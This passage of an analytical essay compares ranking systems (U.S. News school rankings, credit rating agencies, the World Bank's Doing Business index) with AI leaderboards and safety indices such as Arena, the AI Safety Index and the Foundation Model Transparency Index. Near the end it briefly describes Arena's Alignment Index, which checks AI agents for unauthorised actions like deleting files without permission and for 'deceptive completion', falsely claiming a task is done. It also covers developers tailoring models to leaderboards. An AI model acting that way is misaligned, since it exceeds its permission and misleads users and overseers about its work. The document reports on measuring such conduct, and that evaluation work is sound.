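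In January 2018, an article about the school's latest first-place ranking mentioned the 100% GMAT figure. Other administrators at Fox knew the figure was false and reported it to U.S. News, which moved the online programme to its "Unranked" category. When U.S. News ranked the school again, it placed both programmes 41st. Online enrolment dropped to 144 and then 106, and part-time enrolment fell to 89 within three years.

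The effect of rank is harder to isolate here than in the studies of formula changes and page breaks. Fox advertised its first place on billboards and social media, so the growth reflects both rank and marketing. The later fall came with a scandal that would have put off applicants at any rank. Still, one former student testified that he chose Fox over another school only because it ranked first, and the people running the scheme clearly believed that rank brought in money.

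A jury convicted Porat of fraud and conspiracy in November 2021. The judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and fined him $250,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Former Temple Business School Dean Sentenced to Over One Year in Prison*). O'Neill and Gottlieb received probation (TaxProf Blog, 2022). The case was the first business-school rankings scandal to reach a criminal court, according to *Moshe Porat, Former Temple Fox Dean, Sentenced To 14 Months In Prison* (Bleizeffer, 2022).

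Porat argued on appeal that the students had lost nothing because they had received the education they paid for. The appeals court answered that a jury could reasonably find that they had also paid for a degree from a highly ranked programme, and that the degree's value to employers depended partly on the rank. The Supreme Court declined to hear his case in June 2025, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Supreme Court won't review the fraud conviction of former dean of Temple* (2025) reported. A month earlier, it had ruled in another case that wire fraud does not require the victim to suffer an economic loss.

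### What the ranker and the schools did next

Columbia withheld its data in 2022 while it reviewed them, and U.S. News ranked it 18th that September. Because U.S. News did not base the new rank on a corrected submission, the 16-place drop only roughly indicates how much the errors had raised Columbia's position. Thaddeus trusted the new rank no more than the old one, and told a reporter that the sensible course was "paying no attention to these bogus rankings at all" (Fortune, 2022). Columbia opted out again the following year. In 2025 it agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit covering some 22,000 former students, without formally admitting wrongdoing. If all of them claimed, each would get about $273 after legal fees, according to the New York Times report reproduced by TaxProf Blog (2025).

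In late 2022 Yale, Harvard, Georgetown and other leading law schools stopped taking part in the U.S. News rankings, on the grounds that the method conflicted with the principles of legal education, as Georgetown University later summarised. Some medical schools and colleges followed. Yale complained, among other things, that U.S. News gave little credit for graduates whose public-interest jobs the school itself had funded. U.S. News had some reason to be wary of such jobs, because some schools had hired their own graduates to improve their employment rates. But a rule that discounts sham jobs can also discount real ones, and U.S. News agreed to count long-term fellowships in full.

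U.S. News continued to rank law schools that withdrew from its rankings, because American law schools must publish much of the relevant data to keep their accreditation. A school could stop cooperating with U.S. News and stop advertising its rank, but applicants could still look it up.

U.S. News also revised its undergraduate ranking in 2023. It reduced the emphasis on class size and announced that it would no longer rely on data supplied by colleges, a claim Kelchen judged "mostly true". The 2026 edition, however, still combined figures from the universities with federal data. TIME (2026) went further with a new college ranking that takes all its indicators from two federal data collections. Using federal data prevents a school from reporting different figures to the ranker and the government, as Columbia had for its part-time faculty. It would not have corrected the $3.1 billion figure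 for instruction, which came from Columbia's report to the government.

ConsumerAffairs' *US News releases 2026 college rankings with few changes* reports that 79% of ranked colleges returned data to U.S. News in 2025, slightly more than the year before. Among the top 100 national universities, 99 did so. These figures suggest that most colleges still think the ranking matters, but they don't measure applicants' behaviour. It is harder to say whether applicants give the ranking less attention than they used to, because the best estimates of how rank affects applications use data from before the withdrawals.

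### How common gaming is

Interviews are good at revealing methods and motives. An admissions officer can explain why a school sent someone to the part-time programme, which no published figure would show. But people may play down their own school's conduct or exaggerate a rival's, and Espeland and Sauder did not design their interviews to estimate what share of schools used each tactic.

The exposed cases are also biased toward extreme figures, which are the easiest to notice. Columbia reported a larger share of small classes than any other university in the top 100, and Temple claimed that 100% of its new online MBA students had submitted GMAT scores. A school that raised its figure from 60% to 64% would probably have escaped attention. Even Temple's crude falsification may have begun as early as 2010 and lasted eight years.

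The best hint of how common gaming is comes from a minor measure, the student–faculty ratio. Thaddeus found that all of the top ten universities in the ranking appeared to leave graduate students out of this ratio, contrary to the instructions. At Johns Hopkins the ratio fell from 10 to 7 in a single year, which is too fast for hiring to explain. If he is right, bending this rule was normal at the top, and the many less prestigious universities that followed it were at a disadvantage. This is still weak evidence of how common outright falsification is, because bending an ambiguous rule that rivals also bend is far less risky than inventing test data.

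### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI rankings differ in how much they depend on data from the organisations they rank. When a developer runs a benchmark on its own model and announces the score, readers rely on the developer's report much as U.S. News relied on Columbia's report of its class sizes. The score is easier to check, because anyone with access to the model and the test can run it again, whereas Thaddeus had to work out the sizes of thousands of classes. The developer's choice of what to measure is likely to be a harder problem. As with the law schools' part-time programmes, the score for Meta's special version of Llama 4 on LMArena could be accurate and still describe something other than what readers had in mind.

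Arena gathers its own votes, so a developer cannot simply report a better score. It also hides the models' names during voting, so last month's leader gets little direct help from its reputation, unlike a famous law school in a survey. The ranking can still become self-fulfilling if a developer attracts customers or investors by ranking first and spends the proceeds on a better model.

U.S. News publishes once a year, and Temple's first three false wins each stood until the next edition. A continuously updated leaderboard can correct a mistake within days, though even a correction two weeks after a launch may do little harm to a developer that mainly wants good publicity. Frequent updates also give developers faster feedback. A law school that changed its admissions policy had to wait a year or more to see the result, while a developer can adjust a model and try again within weeks. This helps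 honest developers improve their models, but it also helps anyone looking for a weakness in the scoring.

An AI ranker could look closely at the few developers that compete for first place, which U.S. News could hardly do for 1,700 institutions. But the AI ranker would also have more to lose from a quarrel with Google or OpenAI, even if neither company paid it, because a leaderboard missing either one would be much less useful to readers. U.S. News lost almost nothing by removing one business school's online MBA.

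In both university cases, the institution's own employees were able to recognise the false figures because U.S. News had published them. AI rankers could likewise publish the exact model version, its settings and the number of attempts beside each score. A developer's staff could then see whether the entry matched what they had built.

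## What credit ratings show about rankers paid by the ranked

The university cases were about what schools told the ranker. A further problem with credit rating agencies is that they get most of their income from the organisations they judge. Arena now has this problem too, since it sells evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks.

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Standard & Poor's (S&P) grades run from AAA, the safest, to D, which means default, with about twenty steps, called notches, in between. The company, government or bank that sells the debt is called the issuer, and it can usually borrow more cheaply with a better rating.

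### From investors' money to issuers' money

According to *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023), John Moody published the first ratings of corporate securities in 1909, in a book that gave letter grades to most listed railroad bonds. Investors paid for ratings for the next six decades. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same in 1974 (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011, *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*). The usual explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. Under the issuer-pays model, everyone can see a rating for free, but an issuer that dislikes its rating can take its business to another agency.

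Ratings shopping means seeking several agencies' opinions and publishing only the most favorable. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2008) quotes Tom McGuire, a former chief of Moody's, as saying that a bank paid only if the agency delivered the rating it wanted, and could otherwise "tweak the numbers or try its luck with a competitor like S&P". In ratings catering, the agency responds to this pressure by relaxing its standard to win or keep the business.

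### How honest ratings can still mislead

In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, published ratings are too high on average even though no agency inflates its ratings. Each agency makes an unbiased forecast of an asset's value, so its errors average out to zero. But the issuer sees the forecasts before investors do and publishes only the most favourable one, which tends to be higher than the asset's true value.

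The size of this bias depends on how much the agencies disagree. If their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of s notches, the higher of two ratings will be above the truth by an average of s/√π, or about 0.56s. For a simple bond with an s of 0.2, the gain is about a tenth of a notch, which is hardly worth a second agency's fee. For a complicated security with an s of 2, the gain is 1.1 notches, and choosing among three agencies would raise it to 1.7, so more competition makes the problem worse in this model.

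Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, so payment alone cannot explain why inflation became conspicuous only in the 2000s. Skreta and Veldkamp use their model to argue that securities had become complex enough to make shopping for ratings worthwhile. Their argument depends on investors failing to allow for this selection, because anyone who knew that an issuer had picked the best of three ratings could discount that rating.

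Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, allow the agency to lie. Their agency can understate an investment's risk to attract business, and the issuer can buy only the ratings it likes. Some investors trust ratings completely, so a good rating on a bad investment still raises its price, and the issuer will pay for it. The agency's concern for its reputation works against this, because investors who discover the lie will stop relying on its ratings. In simplified form, the agency inflates a rating when

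fee for the favourable rating > chance of exposure × future profits lost

In an invented case, a rating agency earns a $500,000 fee by inflating a rating and would lose $8 million in future profits if exposed. Inflating is profitable at a 5% chance of exposure, when the expected loss is $400,000, but not at 10%, when it is $800,000.

Reputation is therefore a weak restraint when many investors are trusting or when exposure would do the agency little harm. Bolton and colleagues found that, for a given level of honesty, two competing agencies served investors worse than one, because issuers could shop between them. They proposed that issuers pay before the agency offers a rating and that every rating be published. Paying in advance removes the agency's incentive to please the issuer, and full publication makes shopping pointless. Having investors commission the ratings would also reduce the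 bias in Skreta and Veldkamp's model, but too few people might then be willing to pay for any ratings to be produced.

### What happened when the payer changed

Between 1970 and 1974, Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings while S&P still charged investors. Jiang and colleagues compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds to test whether it mattered who paid. While S&P charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

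Both agencies were rating the same bonds, so the change could not have come from S&P taking on safer borrowers. S&P's ratings also rose only where the conflict of interest was greatest, on bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality. If S&P had adopted a more generous method, its ratings of other bonds would probably have risen too. This is strong evidence that the payer influenced the ratings. It is less clear which ratings were right. S&P could have been too strict when investors paid it, because a low rating helps investors negotiate higher interest on a new bond.

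Investors can also want ratings to be too high. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulations make some institutions hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings, so a generous rating on a high-yield bond lets them earn the extra interest without setting aside the extra capital. Having investors pay instead of issuers may therefore only change whose interests influence the rating.

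Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that ratings from Moody's and S&P went up as a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival. The ratings also became less closely related to the yields that investors demanded and worse at predicting default, which fits better with lower standards than with safer companies.

However, whatever helped Fitch gain customers may also have affected ratings, so *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) treats Fitch's market share as endogenous. The Fitch result is therefore weaker evidence about cause than S&P's change of payer, where one agency served as a benchmark for the other.

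### The AAA ratings that failed

The worst failures came in securities such as collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. To make one, a bank pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. Holders of the safest tranche get their money first, so they lose nothing until losses wipe out every tranche below. A rating agency uses a computer model to estimate how many of the loans might fail together, then calculates how large the safest tranche can be and still qualify for an AAA rating. Banks wanted that tranche to be large because investors paid more for AAA debt.

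*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compared one leading agency's calculations with the ratings it gave to 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. On average, the AAA tranches were 12.1% larger than the agency's own model implied. The CDOs that did worst in the model received the largest upward adjustments, and those with larger adjustments later had more severe downgrades.

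Griffin and Tang found that the model's unadjusted calculations were more accurate than the final ratings. Analysts may have good reasons to overrule a model, such as when it omits something important about the CDO's manager, but adjustments made for such reasons should have made the ratings more accurate.

In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (2011), Griffin and Tang also compared two departments within one agency. They found that the division that issued ratings made more favourable assumptions than the surveillance department, which had different financial incentives. Neither a change in the underlying loans nor a long gap between the two departments' reports explained the difference. It is also hard to blame a lack of expertise, since both departments belonged to the same firm.

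Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted more than 2,000 downgrades of such securities in November 2007 alone, 500 of them by more than ten notches. They also found that tranches rated by only one agency, especially S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. Ratings shopping would produce this pattern, because an issuer that reported only one rating may have received a worse one and left it out.

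Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found nearly the reverse: AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, although investors had paid more for tranches with two ratings. If issuers had merely been shopping among honest agencies, a second AAA should have been reassuring. The two agencies often disagreed about the quality of the loans and how likely they were to default together, yet usually arrived at AAA tranches of identical size. Each agency also adjusted its result upward when its competitor had made more lenient assumptions.

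Shopping and catering may both have happened, since one paper examined early downgrades and the other defaults. The evidence for catering is more direct, because the researchers could observe agencies departing from their own calculations in response to a rival.

### The case for issuer-pays, and the reforms

*Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), a report from the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends the issuer-pays model as giving investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even for the mortgage securities and CDOs of the crisis years, higher ratings went with lower default rates over ten years.

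That is a fair point about the order of the ratings, but it does not address the complaint that they were too high. If an agency raised every rating by three notches, the safest securities would still be at the top, but an investor who bought AAA debt expecting it almost never to default would be badly misled.

After the crisis, governments kept the issuer-pays model but supervised the agencies more closely. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 created an office within the US Securities and Exchange Commission to inspect them and required federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. The European Union gave a new authority the power to license and fine agencies. The US Senate had voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate complex securities, which would have made it much harder for issuers to shop for ratings, but the final law only required a study of the idea.

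There is some evidence that supervision helped. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which examines ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, finds that regulatory pressure weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings for market share. It also reports that the effect of competition varied with the competitor. S&P's and Moody's ratings rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after gains by DBRS, a smaller agency.

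### How Arena earns money

Arena had no revenue for its first two and a half years, according to *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. Before it had anything to sell, Arena wrote that it hadn't fully worked out its business model but knew that AI companies wanted neutral evaluation. In September 2025 Arena, then called LMArena, launched AI Evaluations, a paid service for developers and other businesses. Customers receive detailed analyses of how their models perform with Arena's users, samples of the underlying feedback and agreed delivery dates. One stated purpose is to help customers improve their models.

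The company's value rose quickly. The table gives annualised revenue, which takes a recent period's sales and projects them over a year.

| Funding round | Amount raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | none |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | over $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | over $100 million |

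The January valuation comes from Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, and the October figures come from HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena's own press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers and businesses it works with. All three have models on Arena's leaderboard.

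Arena's revenue is less secure than a subscription business's would be. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that chief executive Anastasios Angelopoulos said customers pay for what they use. Sacra says Arena's growth therefore depends on how actively developers test and release models. An unhappy large customer could cut its spending without waiting for a contract to expire. A rating agency faces similar pressure when a client can go to a competitor, although a developer that spent less on Arena would have to find an equally good use for the money.

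A rater's owners, like its customers, can create conflicts of interest. In *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) studied Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, which together held about 23.5% of Moody's between 2001 and 2010. Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to companies in which these investors had important holdings, and the difference grew with the size and length of the holding. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led Arena's October funding round. Khosla was an early backer of OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025. Such overlaps are hard to avoid because venture capital firms invest widely in AI, but the Moody's study gives a reason to disclose them.

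### Arena's safeguards

TechCrunch asked Arena's founders whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is a conflict of interest. In another interview, summarised in Web Directions' *LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, Angelopoulos described the public leaderboard as a "charity" and a loss leader, which is a product that a business gives away or sells cheaply to attract customers for something else. According to the summary, developers cannot pay to put a model on the leaderboard or take one off. The leaderboard attracts customers only while people trust it, so Arena has a commercial reason to protect its reputation. In terms of Bolton and colleagues' model, the future profits at stake are large compared with any one customer's fees.

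When LMArena launched its paid service, it promised to evaluate every public model by the same method regardless of commercial interest. It also promised to keep important datasets public, offer flexible prices to nonprofit organisations and reserve a "sizable portion" of its testing for public and open-source models. Under its later policy, Arena guarantees that at least 20% of contests will be between public models only, and that every contest will include at least one public model. Up to 80% of contests could therefore include an unreleased model. Voters' time is limited, so a company that earns more from developers' tests has some reason to use more of that time on them.

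These rules partly match the remedies that Bolton and colleagues proposed for rating agencies. Developers pay Arena for usage, and its published terms do not make the fee depend on a good score. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not stop the test and it publishes the result, so a developer cannot withdraw a released model that is doing badly. Developers can still disclose results selectively for unreleased models, because only the developer sees the results of its private tests.

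Arena has also released the software that calculates its rankings and a fraction of its data. Outsiders can check the calculation on that fraction, but they cannot rebuild the whole leaderboard. Arena funds independent academic research on evaluation too. This may produce better methods and more scrutiny, though researchers who hope for another grant have a reason to criticize Arena less harshly.

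### Other companies that evaluate models

Arena's closest rival, Yupp, which also asked the public to compare models, closed in March 2026 after raising $33 million. The Next Web reports that Arena had no direct competitor left. On the theory of ratings shopping, this has one advantage, because developers can't use a similar leaderboard as leverage to get better treatment from Arena. But readers also have no close substitute if Arena's standards slip, and developers can still choose which results to advertise from many other benchmarks.

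Angelopoulos said that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Scale AI, Surge and Mercor, which supply developers with human feedback for training models. Supplying feedback is a much larger business, and Mercor's annualised revenue passed $1 billion in 2026, about ten times Arena's. Scale AI also publishes its own leaderboards, and Meta bought a large minority stake in the company in 2025. When Scale ranks a Meta model, it is judging the work of a part-owner. That conflict is more direct than the one Moody's had when it rated companies its shareholders had invested in.

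Arena also helps developers improve the models it ranks. When it tests an unreleased model, it gives the developer conversation data, which the developer can use to make the model more appealing to the same population of voters who will later decide its rank. This may be ordinary product improvement, but customers who test often will receive more data than a small developer that submits one finished model.

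### Where the comparison with credit ratings fails

Credit ratings have had regulatory force that AI rankings lack. Rules and investment mandates have limited banks, insurers and funds to bonds with certain ratings, so a rating could affect demand even if it contained no information, as Bernstein and colleagues point out. No comparable rule makes a company buy the top model on Arena. AI developers should therefore have less reason to pay for a favourable rank, and customers who distrust the ranking can ignore it.

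A ranking can affect behavior without legal force. Moody's ratings of 1909 had no role in regulation, and investors could have worked out most of them from public information. But Bernstein and colleagues found that when Moody gave a bond a lower grade than its market price implied, investors demanded a higher yield. This resembles the finding that college applicants responded to U.S. News ranks they could have calculated themselves.

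Favouritism is also more limited with ranks than with grades, because an agency can give AAA to every client but Arena cannot put every customer in first place. If Arena secretly helped Google, it would harm OpenAI and xAI, which also pay it and have skilled staff who might notice. Developers that do not buy evaluations have less protection, because Arena could favour all its customers over them without harming any customer. The first place to look for bias is therefore Arena's treatment of small developers and open-source models.

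Arena's employees have less discretion over any single result than a rating analyst has, because the raw data are anonymous votes. But they still decide how often each model appears, which votes count and how to correct them. Payment gives them a motive to make those decisions in customers' favour, but it is not evidence that they have done so. The high rankings of customers such as Google are not evidence of this either, since the developers with the best models are also likely to have the most money to spend on testing them.

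Researchers could detect inflated credit ratings because borrowers eventually repaid or defaulted. AI models have no comparable event that would show a rank was wrong. The comparison of S&P with Moody's is a better template because it did not rely on defaults. Researchers could compare each developer's position on Arena with its position on another ranking, and check whether the difference changed after the developer became a paying customer. They would need to know when each customer began paying. They would also need to account for developers using what they bought to build models that Arena's voters prefer, which would raise their scores even if Arena treated everyone alike.

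## Indices published in order to change behaviour

Some rankers openly aim to change the behaviour of those they rank. They combine many indicators into an index and publish it so that a government or company with a low score will try to do better. U.S. News and the credit rating agencies, by contrast, sell information, and the changes they cause in schools and borrowers are mostly a side effect.

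The political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons developed a theory that indicators work as a form of social pressure. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) applies it to the World Bank's influence over business regulation. In their account, a government responds to a ranking because it expects people whose opinion it cares about to see the comparison and react. Raw data rarely attract such an audience, so the comparison has to be simple.

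The pressure can reach a government through domestic politics, its own officials or markets. Voters and business groups can use a rank to judge their leaders, especially if a rival country does better or a leader has publicly promised a certain rank. Officials feel the pressure when an indicator is specific enough to reflect on one ministry and the next edition gives them a deadline. Markets add pressure if investors treat the rank as a credible sign of a well-run economy, or at least if politicians believe they do. A leader who already wants reform can also use a poor rank against opponents at home.

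### The World Bank's Doing Business index

The World Bank put its first data on business regulation online in 2002 and in 2006 began ranking all the countries it covered. A country rose in the Ease of Doing Business ranking by reducing the time or money that firms spent on tasks such as registering a company. Bank staff had written in 2005 that a single rank created pressure to reform because "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

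All three routes operated in India. Narendra Modi promised during his 2013 campaign to improve the country's rank, and as prime minister he aimed to raise it from 130th to 50th, and later to 30th. About a month after he announced the effort, a government department published 46 proposals that closely followed the Bank's indicators. India cut the time to register a business from 27 days to one, and later climbed thirty places in one edition. Modi told foreign investors about his target on almost every trip abroad. His government also ranked India's states, and before an election in Bihar his finance minister attacked Bihar's chief minister over the state's rank of 21st. But Doshi and colleagues accept that Modi would have been a reformer without the ranking.

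To see whether ranking had changed regulation more widely, they followed 134 countries before and after 2006. They measured the steps, days, fees and minimum capital needed to start a business, and allowed for economic growth, type of government and World Bank loans, among other things. All four measures had already been improving, and they improved more after the ranking began. Once the model included a steady yearly trend, the ranking was associated with an immediate further drop of about 2% in steps and 5% in fees, both only weakly significant, and no clear change in days or capital.

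The Bank began ranking every country at once, so there was no unranked group for comparison. Anything else that encouraged deregulation around 2006 could have produced the same result. But the Bank had already published the data and a list of the best and worst performers, so some governments may have responded before the full ranking appeared, which would make the ranking's effect look smaller than it was.

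The evidence that governments planned reforms around the index is stronger. More than 50 countries had committees that used its indicators. Between 2007 and 2014, these countries made 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 elsewhere, and rose 11 places while the others fell 13. Governments that set up committees were probably already keener on reform. But each of their reforms was also associated with a rise of about 1.03 places, compared with 0.55 for other countries, which suggests they chose reforms with the ranking in mind.

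Doshi and colleagues tested whether a country's rank affects investors, using 150 American investment professionals. Everyone read the same four economic facts about an unnamed country. One group also read that it ranked 30th for ease of doing business, another that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank. On a seven-point scale, those who saw 30th were 1.1 points more willing to recommend investing than those who saw 130th. Most of this difference came from the bad rank, which lowered willingness by almost a point compared with no rank. The good rank raised it by only 0.15, which could easily be chance. Investors normally know far more than four facts about a country, so the effect on actual investment is probably smaller.

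### Reforms on paper and the end of the index

A government that wants a better rank can confine its reforms to what the index counts. Indonesia's land minister said one regulation was "made to respond to a survey by the World Bank". The Bank's index mainly recorded what the law required, and an earlier study cited by Doshi and colleagues found that this often differed from what firms experienced. Some firms in low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than firms in higher-ranked ones. Doshi and colleagues looked for gaming in several ways and found no systematic evidence of it. But they did not assess the quality of the reforms, so a law that changed nothing in practice would still have counted as a response to the ranking.

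The index's influence also gave governments a reason to pressure the Bank. China's complaints about its rank led to a formal review in 2013, which recommended dropping the rankings, but the Bank kept them. In 2018 its chief economist, Paul Romer, said he had lost faith in the integrity of the process. According to the Oakland Institute's *Chart of the Week #3*, a critical account, he apologised to Chile, where changes in method had lowered the country's rank under a socialist president and raised it under her conservative successor.

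The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reported in September 2021 that staff had altered data under pressure from senior leaders. China would have fallen to 85th in the 2018 edition, but the changes kept it at 78th. At the time, the Bank was asking its member governments, including China, for more capital. The investigators also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition. The Bank's chief executive at the time of the China changes rejected the findings about her. The Bank ended Doing Business the same month the report came out.

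Unlike in the Columbia and Temple cases, the false figures came from the ranker's own staff. As with credit ratings, the ranker wanted something from those it ranked.

### What the AI indices score

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) applies the same idea to AI companies. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year with the stated aim of "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Seven outside experts volunteer to grade each company on 37 indicators in six domains, using public evidence and the companies' answers to a survey.

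In July 2026 Anthropic came first of nine companies with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received Cs and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades were lowest for existential safety, which concerns preparations for AI powerful enough to threaten humanity, and no company scored above a D+ there.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they tell the public about their main models. Its purpose is "to measure transparency to bring about greater transparency" (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*). The 100 indicators, each worth one point, cover matters such as training data, energy use and how a company enforces its rules for users. Two members of the research team, which is drawn from Stanford and other universities, score every indicator separately, and the companies can then respond.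 IBM scored 95, the average was 41, and xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14.

Arena's Alignment Index, launched on 8 October 2026, scores how models behave when people use them. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which AI agents did real tasks. The index checks for unauthorised actions, such as deleting files without permission, false attribution of statements or facts, and "deceptive completion" (falsely claiming to have finished a task). Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models. Several OpenAI models were near the top and Opus 5.5 was sixth, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a report on Arena's funding by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家.

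Arena says that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in actual use and behaves as people expect. It calls for pressure less openly than the Future of Life Institute does, but a public list of which models deceive their users most will still put pressure on developers. Arena's claim to neutrality is questionable because it sells evaluations to companies on the list.

### Did developers change?

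The transparency index offers the best chance to find out, because it has appeared three times.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers' search of public material |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies' own reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies' reports, researchers' search for the other six |

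Developers seem to have become more transparent for a year and then less so, but changes in the index explain part of both shifts. The 2024 edition kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished information. On average, companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators. The index clearly prompted these disclosures, since the companies wrote the reports at the researchers' request. Some of the new information was easy to give. For example, several developers clarified that they used no human labour to create training data.

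For 2025 the researchers wrote 55 new indicators, revised 36 and kept nine unchanged. They deliberately made several indicators stricter. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, all of which scored below average. Judging from the group averages that Wan and colleagues report, the 2025 average would have been about 49 without these four companies, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the fall from 58.

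Among the companies that returned, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. With so many new indicators, a loss of 2 to 6 points means little. The method is a weaker explanation for Meta's fall, because Amazon and Google were scored on the same indicators and also submitted reports. Mistral submitted no report in 2025, which may explain some of its loss, although Anthropic submitted none either and lost far less. AI21 Labs made the clearest reversal, disclosing its computing, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and withholding them in 2025.

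Cooperation also fell, from fourteen companies submitting reports in 2024 to seven in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia received no score because they declined to take part, whereas U.S. News kept ranking law schools that withdrew.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle of the 2025 table. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a bad rank but have little reason to seek a very good one. This fits the investor experiment, in which a poor rank did harm and a good one brought almost no benefit. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers may ask for more documentation than consumers do, which would be an example of the market route, but these firms may differ in other ways. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on each company's priorities,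 not on industry-wide incentives.

None of these scores measures a change in conduct. A company earns the point for energy by disclosing its consumption, however large, or by stating that it does not have the figure and naming the supplier that does. Disclosure may still improve conduct if someone else acts on it. According to Wan and colleagues, the 2023 edition informed the transparency requirements of the European Union's AI Act. Those requirements could affect companies that do not care about their rank.

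The AI Safety Index covers conduct more directly, and its record is mixed. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024* quotes IEEE Spectrum's report that, in the 2024 edition, Anthropic received a C, Meta failed, and the other four companies received D+ or lower. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since improved. Companies also became more willing to answer questions. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading developers took part in the survey for the first time in the winter 2025 edition. But the grades are experts' judgements on evidence that changes between editions, so small movements are hard to interpret.

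The July 2026 edition also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four highest-ranked companies, had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if they approached certain red lines. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the finding as a sign that voluntary safety measures were eroding before governments had replaced them. Reputational pressure did not prevent the retreat, though there is no way to know whether the companies would have gone further without it.

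Arena reports that alignment has improved across generations of models. It scored all 27 models in one study, so a change of method between editions cannot explain the trend. Developers had built these models before the index existed, so the index cannot have caused the improvement.

### Arguments for and against

The main argument for these indices is that developers already compete for first place in capability, and a safety ranking gives them a reason to compete on safety too. The World Bank's Doing Business index shows that a ranking can get the attention of national leaders. Doshi and colleagues found 51 English-language news stories from 2016 in which senior officials discussed the index, and 14% of those stories quoted heads of state. An AI safety ranking could have similar influence if customers, employees or lawmakers cared about it as much as governments believed investors cared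 about Doing Business.

One objection is that any index depends on value judgements about what to count and how much weight to give it. The World Bank's Doing Business index counted the burden of regulation on firms and left out its benefits to everyone else. Trade unions and the International Labour Organization criticised it for omitting the consequences for workers, and the Bank eventually removed the labour measures from the ranking.

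Almost any weighting of the AI Safety Index's six domains would rank Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in that order. In every domain, Anthropic's letter grade was at least as good as OpenAI's, OpenAI's was at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's was better than Meta's. Only a weighting based almost entirely on risk assessment would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, because OpenAI scored slightly higher in that domain, although both received a C+.

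The choice of indicators and the grading still involve value judgements. Some reviewers, for instance, criticised Anthropic's military work, while someone who thinks democracies need AI for defence might have given the company credit for it. Publishing the reasons for each grade at least lets readers see where they disagree.

A more serious objection is that it is easier for companies to disclose more than to become safer. Ten of the safety index's 37 indicators concern information sharing, and all nine companies received a better grade for information sharing than for existential safety. A company could improve its overall score by publishing more documents without making its systems safer.

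Defenders can answer that outsiders need disclosure to judge safety. Reviewers could criticise the four leading companies for weakening their pledges only because the companies had made them in public. But reviewers cannot criticise a company for weakening a pledge it never made. An index should therefore penalise missing commitments at least as heavily as weakened ones, or it will discourage companies from making any.

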